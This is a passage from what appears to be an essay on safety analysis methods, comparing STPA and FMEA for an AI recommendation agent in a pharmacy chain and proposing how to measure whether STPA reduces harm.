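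An FMEA of the pharmacy would usefully list a wrong recommendation as a possible failure of the agent and the pharmacist's review as the safeguard. A good team would also ask how often pharmacists catch such errors, and might notice that they catch fewer when reviews are shorter. The team would be less likely to examine the new explanations, because the model provider made them clearer on purpose and nobody would call that a failure. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside for a similar reason, but they did not run it on their example to see what it would miss.

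The handbook's claims are promising but hard to assess. Leveson and Thomas invented or developed the method, and for details they refer readers to talks at workshops about it. The most persuasive comparisons are those in which the analysts did not know about the accident, because hindsight could not guide their analysis. A reader would still need to know how many comparisons there were, whether the teams had equal skill and time, and how many of the extra scenarios were worth acting on. More scenarios are not necessarily better, as hospitals found with sepsis alarms.

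There is therefore reasonable evidence that STPA helps people find hazards they might otherwise miss, but the AI studies do not show that it reduces harm. Injuries alone would be a poor measure for a single company. If the pharmacy chain normally has two serious injuries a year, it would have one or none in about 41% of years by chance, so a good year after an STPA would prove little. Pharmacists miss a much larger number of wrong approvals, which the chain can measure every month. Several chains could use STPA in half their pharmacies and FMEA in the rest, with equal time for both, and compare how many wrong supplies reached patients.
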